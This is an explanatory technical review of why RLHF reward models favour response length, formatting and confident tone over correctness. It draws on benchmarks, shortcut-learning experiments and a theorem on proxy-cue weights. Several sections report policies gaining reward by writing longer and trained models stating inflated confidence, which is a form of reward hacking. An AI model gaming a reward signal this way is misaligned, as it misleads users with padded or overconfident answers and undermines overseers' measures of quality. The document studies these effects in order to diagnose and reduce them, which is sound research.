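# Why learned reward models follow length and style instead of quality

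## What is a reward model, and when do length and quality compete as cues?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would favour that response. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models, or to pick the best of several responses. The network learns from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one somebody chose. Many reward models give higher scores to longer, more formatted or more confident responses, whether or not those responses are better.

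Developers do not intend reward models to follow length instead of quality. In the training data, longer responses win somewhat more often and better responses also win more often, so a network trained to reproduce the labels can use either cue. Researchers had already studied this kind of competition in image classifiers and small language models, usually calling it shortcut learning, and their work offers several explanations of which cue a network learns to use.

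### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model, now called the policy, to earn high scores from the reward model. RLHF is now one training stage among several, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style. A reward model should therefore respond somewhat to style, which makes it harder to say when it responds too much.

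To label a pair, an annotator typically reads the two responses side by side and rates them on a scale, for example five points from "A much better" to "B much better", or eight points with no option for a tie. Developers usually reduce the rating to a binary label before training, so a strong preference counts the same as a faint one. The label is also only relative, and Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong.

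Not all labels come from people. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets, and "preferred" means something slightly different in each. The first has 19,600 comparisons of long answers with human labels. The second has 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. The third has 40,000 synthetic pairs, in which a language model wrote both responses under prompts that asked, for example, for an unhelpful one.

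The reward model itself usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state into a single number. The standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, reads that number at the last token of the response and discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models handle text.)

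The Bradley–Terry model then links scores to choices. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), the probability that A wins is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.7 give the same probability.

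Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected).

The loss on this pair is −log 0.62, about 0.47, if the annotator chose A, and −log 0.38, about 0.97, if the annotator chose B. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 whichever response the annotator chose. The correction is also larger when the model gave the annotator's choice a lower probability. The gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus that probability, which is 0.38 if the annotator chose A and 0.62 if the annotator chose B.

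The formula doesn't include the annotator's reason for choosing A. If A was more accurate, longer and better laid out, then any change to the network that raises scores for accuracy, length or layout lowers the loss on that pair. The rest of the dataset can separate the three only through pairs in which they don't all favor the same response.

In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Singhal and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a common choice, to maximise

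R(x, y) − λ · KL(policy, starting model),

where R(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy's distribution over responses moves away from that of the model it started from, and λ sets its strength. A mild dependence on length may cost a reward model little accuracy in ranking pairs. Under this objective it gives the policy a way to gain score simply by writing more. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and fits the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself, whose probabilities then act as an implicit score. The same competition between properties arises there.

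### Cues, predictivity, availability and reliance

A cue is any property of a response that a reward model could use to predict the label. The quality cue is the property the labels were meant to track, such as correctness or helpfulness. A proxy cue is a different property that correlates with the labels in training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives simple examples of proxy cues: the number of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the query. A few lines of code can compute any of these, but not helpfulness.

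Three more terms come, with small changes, from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023). A cue's predictivity is how often that cue alone points to the chosen response in the training data. For length, this is the share of pairs in which the longer response was chosen. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports a share of 56% to 63% across open preference datasets, based on earlier counts by Singhal and colleagues.

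Availability is how easily a given network can extract a cue from its input, regardless of how predictive the cue is. Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could adjust availability. They made a cue more available by enlarging its contribution to the input, and less available by passing it through layers of a random nonlinear network, which later layers would have to undo.

Reliance is how much a trained model's score changes when one cue changes and the others stay fixed. One way to measure it is to build pairs of responses that match in quality and differ only in surface features, then compare their scores. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) average the squared score difference over a set of such pairs. Relying on a proxy cue is not always a mistake, because when the proxy and quality cues are correlated in the data, even the best possible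 predictor of the labels may use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure excess reliance, which is the network's reliance minus that of an optimal classifier.

### How a designed experiment separates two cues

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran a controlled test of this competition in text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to sort sentences into two classes, and built the training set so that a grammatical rule and a surface rule each gave the correct label for every sentence. One of the surface rules used sentence length. The sentences below illustrate the design, with "the main verb ends in -ing" as the grammatical rule and "the sentence has more than six words" as the surface rule.

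| Sentence | Use | Label by grammar | Label by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cats that live behind the old bakery are purring. | Training | 1 | 1 |
| Cats who are eating purr. | Training | 0 | 0 |
| Cats are purring. | Conflict test | 1 | 0 |
| The cats who are eating behind the old bakery purr. | Conflict test | 0 | 1 |

Both rules give the same answers on the training sentences, so the conflict sentences are needed to show which rule the network learned. Warstadt and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's answers and the grammatical labels on the conflict sentences. A score of 1 means the network consistently followed the grammatical rule, −1 means it consistently followed the surface rule, and 0 means it favored neither.

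Before comparing the rules, the experimenters checked that each network could learn each rule from data in which nothing else predicted the label. Otherwise, a network might have followed length only because it could not detect the grammar. They also drew the test sentences from different templates than the training sentences, so that a network could not succeed by memorising patterns. In another version of the experiment, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences that contradicted the surface rule, to see how much contrary evidence it took to change the outcome.

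Accuracy on an ordinary test set doesn't show which cue a model relies on. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small image network to name one of four shapes, using images whose texture nearly always matched the shape. The network scored 100% on test images with the same match. When shape and texture disagreed, it named the correct shape only 3.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and named the shape usually paired with the texture 93.7% of the time.

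Conflict tests may not fully separate the cues. The best-known set in vision has 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples where the two are not fully separated. The usual score, shape answers divided by the total of shape and texture answers, also leaves out every image for which the network gave neither answer.

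The nearest equivalent for reward models is RM-Bench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues describe. Its builders took pairs of a correct and an incorrect response and had a language model rewrite each response in plainer styles, which gave a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. Matching each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine pairings per original pair. In the "Easy" pairings the correct response has the richer style, in "Normal" the styles match, and in "Hard" the incorrect response has the richer style. The Hard pairings are a conflict test, and the reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on unmodified data got 42.4% of them right, compared with 87.6% of the Easy pairings.

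### Where reward models depart from the designed case

In the experiments above, researchers chose how well each cue predicted the label. When Park and colleagues raised the rate at which texture matched the label in a ten-digit version of their task, accuracy on conflicting images fell from 0.589 at a chance-level match to 0.383 at a 75% match and 0.005 at a perfect match. In preference data, how well length predicts the label and how strongly it correlates with quality depend on which models wrote the responses and what annotators liked, rather than on a researcher's choice. Singhal and colleagues allow that rewarding length may be legitimate, since longer answers can carry more information.

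Quality has no exact measure, so how well it predicts human preferences is unknown. Researchers can also only approximately hold it fixed while changing length, because a rewrite that adds words may add substance, and one that cuts words may remove some. Theoretical work often avoids this problem. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) assumes that human preferences stay the same when surface features change and quality does not. Yet it also gives annotators who favour longer responses at equal quality as an example of where the spurious correlation comes from. If some labels arose that way, a reward model that follows length is partly reproducing its annotators' taste, and the problem lies in the labels as much as in the learning.

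The labels are also noisy. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical ceiling for models trained on such labels, but a model could exceed it. If each expert independently matched some shared verdict about 83% of the time, two experts would agree on about 71% of pairs, while a model that always gave the shared verdict would match a single expert on about 83%. Even a perfect measure of quality would leave many choices in such labels unexplained, which would not happen in a designed experiment with error-free labels. A second cue can explain some of those choices.

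Pretraining adds an uncontrolled variable. A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and that training affects which cue it follows. Warstadt and colleagues found that versions of RoBERTa with little pretraining could detect grammatical features but still followed surface ones. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words favored the grammatical features with some regularity. So a model can detect a cue without using it, and results from networks trained from random weights may not apply to reward models.

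A reward model's reliance on a cue such as length is a matter of degree. For example, a model's score might rise by 0.002 for each extra word and by 1 for each step on a quality scale. Between two equally good responses, 250 extra words add 0.5 to the score, the same gap as in the worked pair above, and the model gives the longer response a 0.62 probability of being preferred. With the same length difference, if the shorter response is better by 0.3 of a step, the model still scores the longer one higher, but if it is better by 0.8 of a step, the model scores the shorter one higher. The same model can therefore fail one test where length and quality conflict and pass another. A score on the Hard split depends on both how much the model relies on style and how large the style differences are that the benchmark's builders happened to write.

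These departures limit what we can conclude from this case. A measured response to length shows that the network uses length or something correlated with it, but not why, because five candidate explanations predict the same response.

- **Predictivity:** the network relies on each cue to the extent that the cue helps to predict the labels, and length does help.
- **Description length:** the network settles on the rule that takes the fewest bits to state once the bits needed to correct its errors are added, an account that Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, test on coloured digits.
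- **Sensitivity:** the network favours functions whose output seldom changes when a single input token changes, and swapping one word for another leaves a response about as long as it was.
- **Availability:** the network uses the cue that it can most easily extract from its input, even where another cue predicts the labels better.
- **Learning speed:** the cue that training picks up first keeps its lead, an idea that fits the finding in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) that the favoured cue was also the one that took fewer passes through the data to learn.

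## How strongly do reward models follow length, formatting and confident tone?

### Length in early reward models

Researchers noticed early on that language models write longer responses after RLHF, and mostly attributed this to the reinforcement-learning algorithm. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues traced much of the increase to the reward models instead. They used three preference datasets. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs for answers to web questions (WebGPT), 59.6% for Stack Exchange and 63.1% for a set of synthetic dialogues. They trained a reward model on each dataset, sampled eight responses per prompt, and computed the correlation between length and score within each set of eight. The average correlations were 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for the synthetic dialogues.

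So length predicts the labels little better than chance but accounts for a large part of the variation in the scores. Accuracy and correlation are on different scales, though. A model that scored WebGPT responses by length alone would show a correlation of 1 while getting 55.7% of the pairs right. The actual WebGPT model got 61.5% right, so it had apparently learned little besides length. The correlation also doesn't rise with how well length predicts the labels, since it is highest on WebGPT, where length predicts them worst of the three datasets. It is lowest on Stack Exchange, where the reward model got 70% of pairs right and probably had other cues to use.

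Singhal and colleagues next trained a policy against each reward model. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on the dialogue data. To separate out the effect of length, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of responses in each bin, is the gain in reward at constant length. On WebGPT this was 0.02 out of a total gain of 0.82, which they report as 2%. The share was 27% on the dialogue data and 53% on Stack Exchange, where the starting model already wrote close to the length limit and responses could not get much longer.

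The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the WebGPT policy wrote so much more after training that few length bins held responses from both models. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, average length rose only to 120 tokens and the lengths overlapped better. The share of the gain at constant length was then 15%, so most of the gain still came from writing more.

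Their last test removed the learned reward model altogether. They trained a policy on a score that depended only on length:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|,

where L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. A response of 156 tokens scores 1, and responses of 78 or 234 tokens both score 0.5. Simulated annotators, which were language models, then compared each trained policy with the starting model. On WebGPT they chose the length-trained policy 56% of the time and the policy trained on the learned reward model 58% of the time. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack Exchange, and 64% and 63% on the dialogue data.

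Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that simulated annotators may favour length, but this can't fully explain the results. When the researchers sampled eight responses from the starting WebGPT model and kept the longest, the responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained policy won 56% with 118 tokens. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the length-trained policy won 53%. The researchers guess that the penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the policy has to fill the extra space with description. On this reading, length was a usable training signal, and the learned reward models added little that the simulated annotators could detect.

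### How RM-Bench sets style against correctness

A correlation between length and reward doesn't show whether the longer responses deserved their scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by using pairs in which one response is known to be wrong. Earlier benchmarks often took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both responses in most pairs.

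They obtained the wrong responses differently depending on the domain. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into a correct answer, and human annotators checked both versions. For code and mathematics, they sampled many solutions and kept one correct and one incorrect, using unit tests to check code and known answers to check mathematics. The safety pairs include harmful requests, where the right response is a refusal, and harmless questions that sound alarming, where a refusal is wrong.

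GPT-4o writes detailed, formatted text by default, so Liu, Yao and colleagues had it strip out the Markdown and then summarise the result to get the two plainer styles. The nine pairings fall into the three splits as follows:

| Correct response | Against concise incorrect | Against detailed incorrect | Against detailed incorrect with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
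| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The question and the error stay roughly the same across the grid, and only the style changes. A reward model that ignored style would therefore have about the same accuracy in all nine cells. A model that used only style would get every Easy pair right and every Hard pair wrong, which is why the Hard pairs serve as the conflict test.

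The unmodified reward model of Wang and colleagues, built from Google's Gemma 2 9B, picked the correct response in 70.6% of Normal pairs, where the two responses have matched styles. Accuracy rose 17 points to 87.6% when the correct response had the richer style, and fell 28 points to 42.4%, below chance, when the incorrect response did.

In one of the benchmark's examples, a 2024 reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat that mentions quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a vague closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply a 54% chance that the longer, wrong sentence is preferred to the correct one.

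Larger models do better on all three splits, but the gap between Easy and Hard remains. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports 86.7% on Easy and 45.7% on Hard for a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 92.8% and 52.4% for one with 70 billion. The gap is about 40 points for both, so although the larger model is better at spotting the error, style lowers its accuracy by about as much.

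A Hard score also depends on how visible the error is. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports Hard scores by domain for five public reward models, averaging 26% for chat, 32% for code, 41% for mathematics and 85% for safety. These averages don't correspond to the differences in length. A concise correct answer to a coding problem has about 500 tokens and the longest incorrect version about 660, yet the models usually scored the incorrect one higher. In the safety pairs, the incorrect response can be more than ten times as long, but the models usually got the pair right. A subtle bug is harder to detect than the difference between a refusal and harmful instructions, so style seems to decide the outcome mainly when the model detects little difference in content.

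The concise chat responses average 40 tokens, against roughly 350 to 490 for the others, so they must leave out a lot of substance. A reward model that scores them lower is responding partly to missing information, although the response it scores higher still contains a factual error.

### Newer models and verbose arithmetic

Developers have since tried to train reward models not to rely on length, for example by selecting preference pairs more carefully. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this has worked, using five public reward models: an older one based on a network called DeBERTa, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the research institute AllenAI. At the time, one of the Skywork models led RewardBench 2, a widely used ranking of reward models.

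Their length test uses school arithmetic problems, because a solution can be made longer without changing its answer. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the experimenters kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution at two or three times the length, producing verbose versions that averaged 477 words. The experimenters checked whether each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the concise version and then the verbose one.

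| Reward model | Accuracy with concise correct solution | Accuracy with verbose correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa couldn't tell correct from incorrect solutions when they were about equally long, so its 83.7% almost entirely reflects length. The four newer models recognise correct solutions fairly well, but they often score a padded correct solution below a wrong one of ordinary length. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection. Some of the penalty may be deserved, since padding makes an arithmetic solution worse to read and a small model may introduce mistakes while adding it. But a 25-point loss of accuracy is hard to justify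 when the other solution has the wrong answer.

Despite the penalty on arithmetic, reward still rises with length for the leading Skywork model across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of that correlation may reflect real differences in quality. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, using general instructions, the correlation between reward and length had an average magnitude of only 0.10 across the five models. Singhal and colleagues found 0.55 to 0.72 with a similar calculation in 2023. The prompts and responses differ, so the comparison is loose, but the drop is large. Length still affects the scores of newer reward models, but much less than it used to, and the direction of the effect varies with the task.

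### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because deleting the asterisks around a phrase leaves the words in place. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected responses that contained a given type of formatting, removed it, and checked which version each model scored higher. They made 200 pairs for each type. A model unaffected by the formatting would favour the formatted version about half the time, counting ties as half a win. The table gives results for three reward models and for GPT-4 Turbo, which chose between the responses directly.

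| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |

Bold text raised the score in nearly every pair for two of the reward models. Emojis and exclamation marks lowered it more often than not for FsfairX and OffsetBias, while GPT-4 Turbo favoured both. The models therefore do not favour decoration in general. OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. After that training, it relied less on bold text and more on lists.

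For FsfairX, the direction of these preferences broadly follows its training data, where 15.4% of chosen responses and 15.9% of rejected ones contained exclamation marks. Despite this small difference, the model scored the version with exclamation marks lower in most pairs, so the data may explain the direction of a preference but not its strength.

Comparing naturally occurring responses can get the direction of a reward model's bias wrong. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* splits the pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by which response has more exclamation marks. FsfairX got 90.8% right when the correct response had more and 71.1% when it had fewer, which suggests a preference for them. But in Zhang and colleagues' pairs, which differ only in exclamation marks, FsfairX gave lower scores to the responses with more of them. Responses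 with more exclamation marks probably have other features that FsfairX scores highly, such as greater length, and a simple split mixes the effects of those features with the effect of the marks.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every response with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. They then added a few pairs in which the responses differed only in whether they used bold text or a list, and the label favoured the one that did. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the rate at which the model favoured lists rose from 51% to 77.5%, and the rate for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. With only 0.14%, the rate for lists still reached 71.5%. In the added pairs, only the formatting could explain the label. Ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once, so the same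 number of them might have a much smaller effect.

The baseline leaned slightly toward bold text (57.5%), even though its preference data contained none. The lean must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the chat model that Zhang and colleagues started with.

These tests of single patterns date from 2024. For newer models, most of the evidence on formatting comes from tests that vary length as well, such as the Hard pairings of RM-Bench. Liu, Miao and colleagues found that one Skywork-V2 model with 1.7 billion parameters got 31.5% of the Hard chat pairs right, compared with 16.5% for an older model based on Mistral 7B. The newer model still usually preferred the richer style, but less often than the older one.

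### Stated confidence and hedging

A response can also sound more or less confident without changing its answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this affects reward scores. They took response pairs from RewardBench, added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and made two copies of each response, one ending with a random rating from 7 to 10 (such as "Confidence: 9") and one with a rating from 0 to 3. Every reward model they tested tended to score the high-confidence copy higher. This held for both the responses RewardBench marks as better and those it marks as worse, though the size of the effect varied between models. A well-calibrated reward model would favour low confidence on a wrong answer.

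The effect was weaker when Leng and colleagues left out the instruction that explained the scale, so the models seem to respond partly to what the number means in context. Preference datasets seldom contain ratings in this format, so the models probably didn't learn to reward them directly from the labels. They may have learned to reward confident language and extended this to stated numbers, using what the underlying language model had already learned about confidence.

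Leng and colleagues tested chat models on multiple-choice questions before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence was spread over the scale before training and clustered near the top afterwards. This is consistent with training against a reward model that favours confidence, but DPO models, which have no separate reward model, changed in the same way.

Fein and colleagues tested hedging in words, comparing "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" on four sets of questions. By their standard, a direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. When they hedged the correct answer and left the wrong one direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer models. DeBERTa's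 accuracy was often close to chance to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

Wrong answers give the clearest evidence, because hedging should raise their scores. On arithmetic questions, the four newer models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version in only 0.7% to 5.6% of cases. The AllenAI model was an exception on one set of general-knowledge questions, favouring the hedged version 62.6% of the time. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each model's top-scoring answers and checked whether the label the model favoured correlated with correctness. The highest correlation among the five models was 0.35.

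The newer reward models largely no longer favour responses just for being long, and on arithmetic they penalise length, but they still penalise expressions of doubt, often heavily. Some of the penalty for doubt may come from annotators. People asking a factual question usually want a direct answer, and an annotator who can't check the facts has little reason to reward a response that admits it may be wrong.

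### Conflicts from real votes

RM-Bench and the arithmetic test both rely on rewritten responses, which may have quirks that ordinary responses lack. Liu, Miao and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict, a conflict test that uses no rewriting. It draws on votes from Arena, a website where people compare two chatbot responses to their own question and choose the one they prefer. They limited the data to single-turn comparisons in English with no code and a clear winner. From these, they kept pairs in which the voter chose the shorter response and the other response was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. The final set has 1,000 pairs.

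Five public reward models agreed with the voters in 20.3% to 50.7% of these pairs, with an average of 32.8%. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model scored only 22.9%, even though smaller and larger models in the same family scored verbose arithmetic solutions lower. The two tests differ in subject, and the arithmetic solutions were rewritten to be longer with no instruction to add formatting. The Skywork models may therefore penalise padding in mathematics and reward it in conversation, or they may respond mainly to Markdown. Neither test can distinguish between these explanations.

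The low scores partly reflect how the pairs were selected, because keeping only votes for the shorter response also selects for voters' mistakes. If the longer response is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and voters pick the better response 80% of the time, they will choose the shorter response in 44 pairs, 12 of them by mistake. A reward model that always recognised the better response would agree with only the other 32 votes, or 73% of the 44. The real figures for Arena are unknown, and the test contains no pairs in which the voter chose the longer response, so it can't measure how much accuracy each model loses to style. Still, the average score of 32.8% is far below the 73% that selection alone would produce under these assumptions.

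The preference also carries over to policies trained on such a model. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small policies against the reward model with the lowest Arena score, which is based on Mistral 7B, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the responses on a ten-point quality scale. One policy's average response grew from 274 to 331 words, while its quality rating went from 4.24 to 4.29. The other's grew from 301 to 318 words, and its rating rose from 3.85 to 4.02. Claude Sonnet 5 rated both policies as more needlessly verbose than before.

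## How much would an ideal learner rely on length?

Longer responses win more often in the training data, so even the best possible predictor of the labels may give length some weight. A reward model over-relies on length only to the extent that it gives length more weight than that predictor would.

Hermann and colleagues could calculate how much an ideal predictor would rely on a shortcut because they generated the data themselves. Each example had two hidden values, a core cue that pointed to the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was usually less predictive. Linear discriminant analysis gives the optimal classifier for such data, and they compared its decisions with the network's on a grid of 900 test points. No such formula exists for preference data, but simple cases can still show what an ideal learner would do.

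### Why a high correlation with length is not enough

In the WebGPT data, the longer response won 55.7% of the time. A predictor that used only which response was longer should put the log-odds of that response winning at ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference in scores, so an ideal length-only reward model would score the longer response in a typical pair about 0.23 higher.

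The correlation between that model's scores and length would still be close to 1, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged. Suppose one model adds 0.002 to the score for each extra word and another adds 0.02. Both models' scores have a correlation of exactly 1 with length. But when one response is 100 words longer than the other, the first model gives it a 55% chance of winning, which is about right for WebGPT, and the second gives it an 88% chance.

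Training discourages the second kind of model. A model that ignores length has an average loss of 0.693 on the WebGPT pairs. Giving the longer response log-odds of 0.23 lowers the loss to 0.687, but log-odds of 0.46 bring it back to about 0.693, and log-odds of 1 raise it to 0.756. So if length were the only cue, a model trained on enough data should settle near 0.23. The correlation of 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT can't show whether their reward model did.

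### A theorem about proxy cues

Moya and colleagues argue that preference training generally leads to reliance on proxy cues and that more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. Their theorem covers models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Some features are causal, meaning that they determine quality, and the others are spurious. The proof is for DPO, and an appendix treats reward-model training as a special case. With one feature of each kind, the score is

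score = a · quality + b · length.

The weights a and b start at zero, so the model at first gives both responses in every pair a probability of 0.5. The first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is m_q for quality and m_l for length. If chosen responses are longer on average, the weight on length rises from the first step.

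As the weights grow, pairs that the model already predicts well have less influence on the gradient. The theorem replaces this curved relationship with a straight line, which is accurate while score differences stay below about 1, and solves for the weights at which the average gradient is zero. If the quality and length differences are both scaled to a mean square of 1, and c is the average of their product (roughly their correlation), the weight on length is

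b = 2(m_l − c · m_q) / (1 − c²).

This weight, b, can be non-zero for two reasons. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which produces the mean bias m_l, and length and quality are correlated, which produces the leakage term c · m_q. According to the theorem, b is "generically" non-zero if either m_l or c is non-zero.

Because of the minus sign, leakage lowers the weight on length when length correlates with quality and chosen responses are better on average. If longer responses tend to be better but win no more often than shorter ones, annotators must be choosing the shorter of two equally good responses, so the fitted weight on length is negative.

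"Generically" means everywhere except on a set of measure zero. If someone drew m_l, m_q and c at random from continuous ranges, the chance that m_l would exactly equal c · m_q would be zero, so the proof sets that case aside. But in preference data, all three numbers depend on the same responses, and the annotator's way of choosing links them.

### When annotators judge only quality

The following calculation is not part of the paper's proof. Suppose an annotator judges only quality and follows the Bradley–Terry model. If response A is better than response B by d, the annotator chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^−kd), where k measures how reliably the annotator picks the better response. When d is small, this probability is about 1/2 + kd/4.

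The quality difference between the chosen and rejected responses is d when A wins and −d when B wins, so its expected value is d multiplied by kd/2. If A is longer than B by h, the expected length difference is h multiplied by kd/2. Averaging over all pairs gives

m_q = k/2 and m_l = c · k/2.

So m_l equals c · m_q, and the two terms in the formula for b cancel. For example, if k = 0.5 and c = 0.3, then m_q is 0.25 and m_l is 0.075. The weight on length is 2(0.075 − 0.3 × 0.25)/0.91, or 0. The weight on quality, from the matching formula, is 2(0.25 − 0.3 × 0.075)/0.91, or 0.5, which equals the annotator's k.

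The result holds without the straight-line approximation. The expected loss on any pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true probability. A weight of k on quality and zero on length makes the two equal on every pair, and no other weights do unless quality and length are perfectly correlated. An ideal learner that could measure quality exactly would therefore give length no weight, even though chosen responses are longer on average.

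This doesn't contradict the theorem, which excludes exact cancellation, but the excluded case is important. A Bradley–Terry annotator produces that cancellation while satisfying the paper's assumption that surface features don't affect preferences. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) summarises the result as holding with no misspecified preferences and with infinite data. For this annotator, those two conditions are not enough for the result to hold. The labels must also depend on something besides quality, or the model must be unable to measure quality exactly.

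Even here, the first gradient step puts some weight on length. With c = 0.3, that weight initially grows 0.3 times as fast as the weight on quality, and later training has to bring it back to zero. If training stopped early, some of it would remain.

### How the experiments generated their labels

The appendix describes three ways of generating data for the linear models, which differ in whether the terms should cancel. In one, the experimenters drew the differences between chosen and rejected responses directly from a normal distribution with a non-zero mean. No annotator linked the averages to the correlations, so nothing would make the terms cancel. In another, the simulated annotator's choices depended on the spurious features as well as the causal ones, so an accurate predictor of the labels should use both.

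In the BT_causal case, as in the calculation above, the annotator judged only causal features, and the spurious features were correlated with them. During training, the weights on the spurious features rose past the predicted value and then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to score differences that had grown too large for the straight-line approximation. The weights may also have still been falling towards zero when training stopped.

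Their small reward-model example has a different problem. It trains on comparisons among five items, and the spurious feature changes only when one of the causal features changes by the same amount, so no number of such comparisons can separate the two. A model that starts from zero will split the weight evenly between them. Similarly, a network could follow either rule in the ambiguous training sentences of Warstadt and colleagues.

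Another linear experiment is harder to explain. According to its listed settings, the labels depend only on causal features, yet accuracy levelled off just below chance when the spurious features changed sign. The experimenters limited the size of the weights, which could leave some weight on the spurious features, but not enough to push accuracy below chance. Elsewhere, the appendix describes labels that depend on all the features, which could explain the result.

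The neural-network test is closer to practice because the network has to find the features itself. Each response has a hidden quality value, which alone determines the labels. Ten causal features track this value with a noise scale of 1.0. Ten spurious features and a shortcut value also track it, and the shortcut has a noise scale of only 0.15. A fixed random network mixes the features and the shortcut, and a three-layer network learns to score the result. When the experimenters reversed the relationship between the spurious features and quality, accuracy was about 25%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and it stayed near that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

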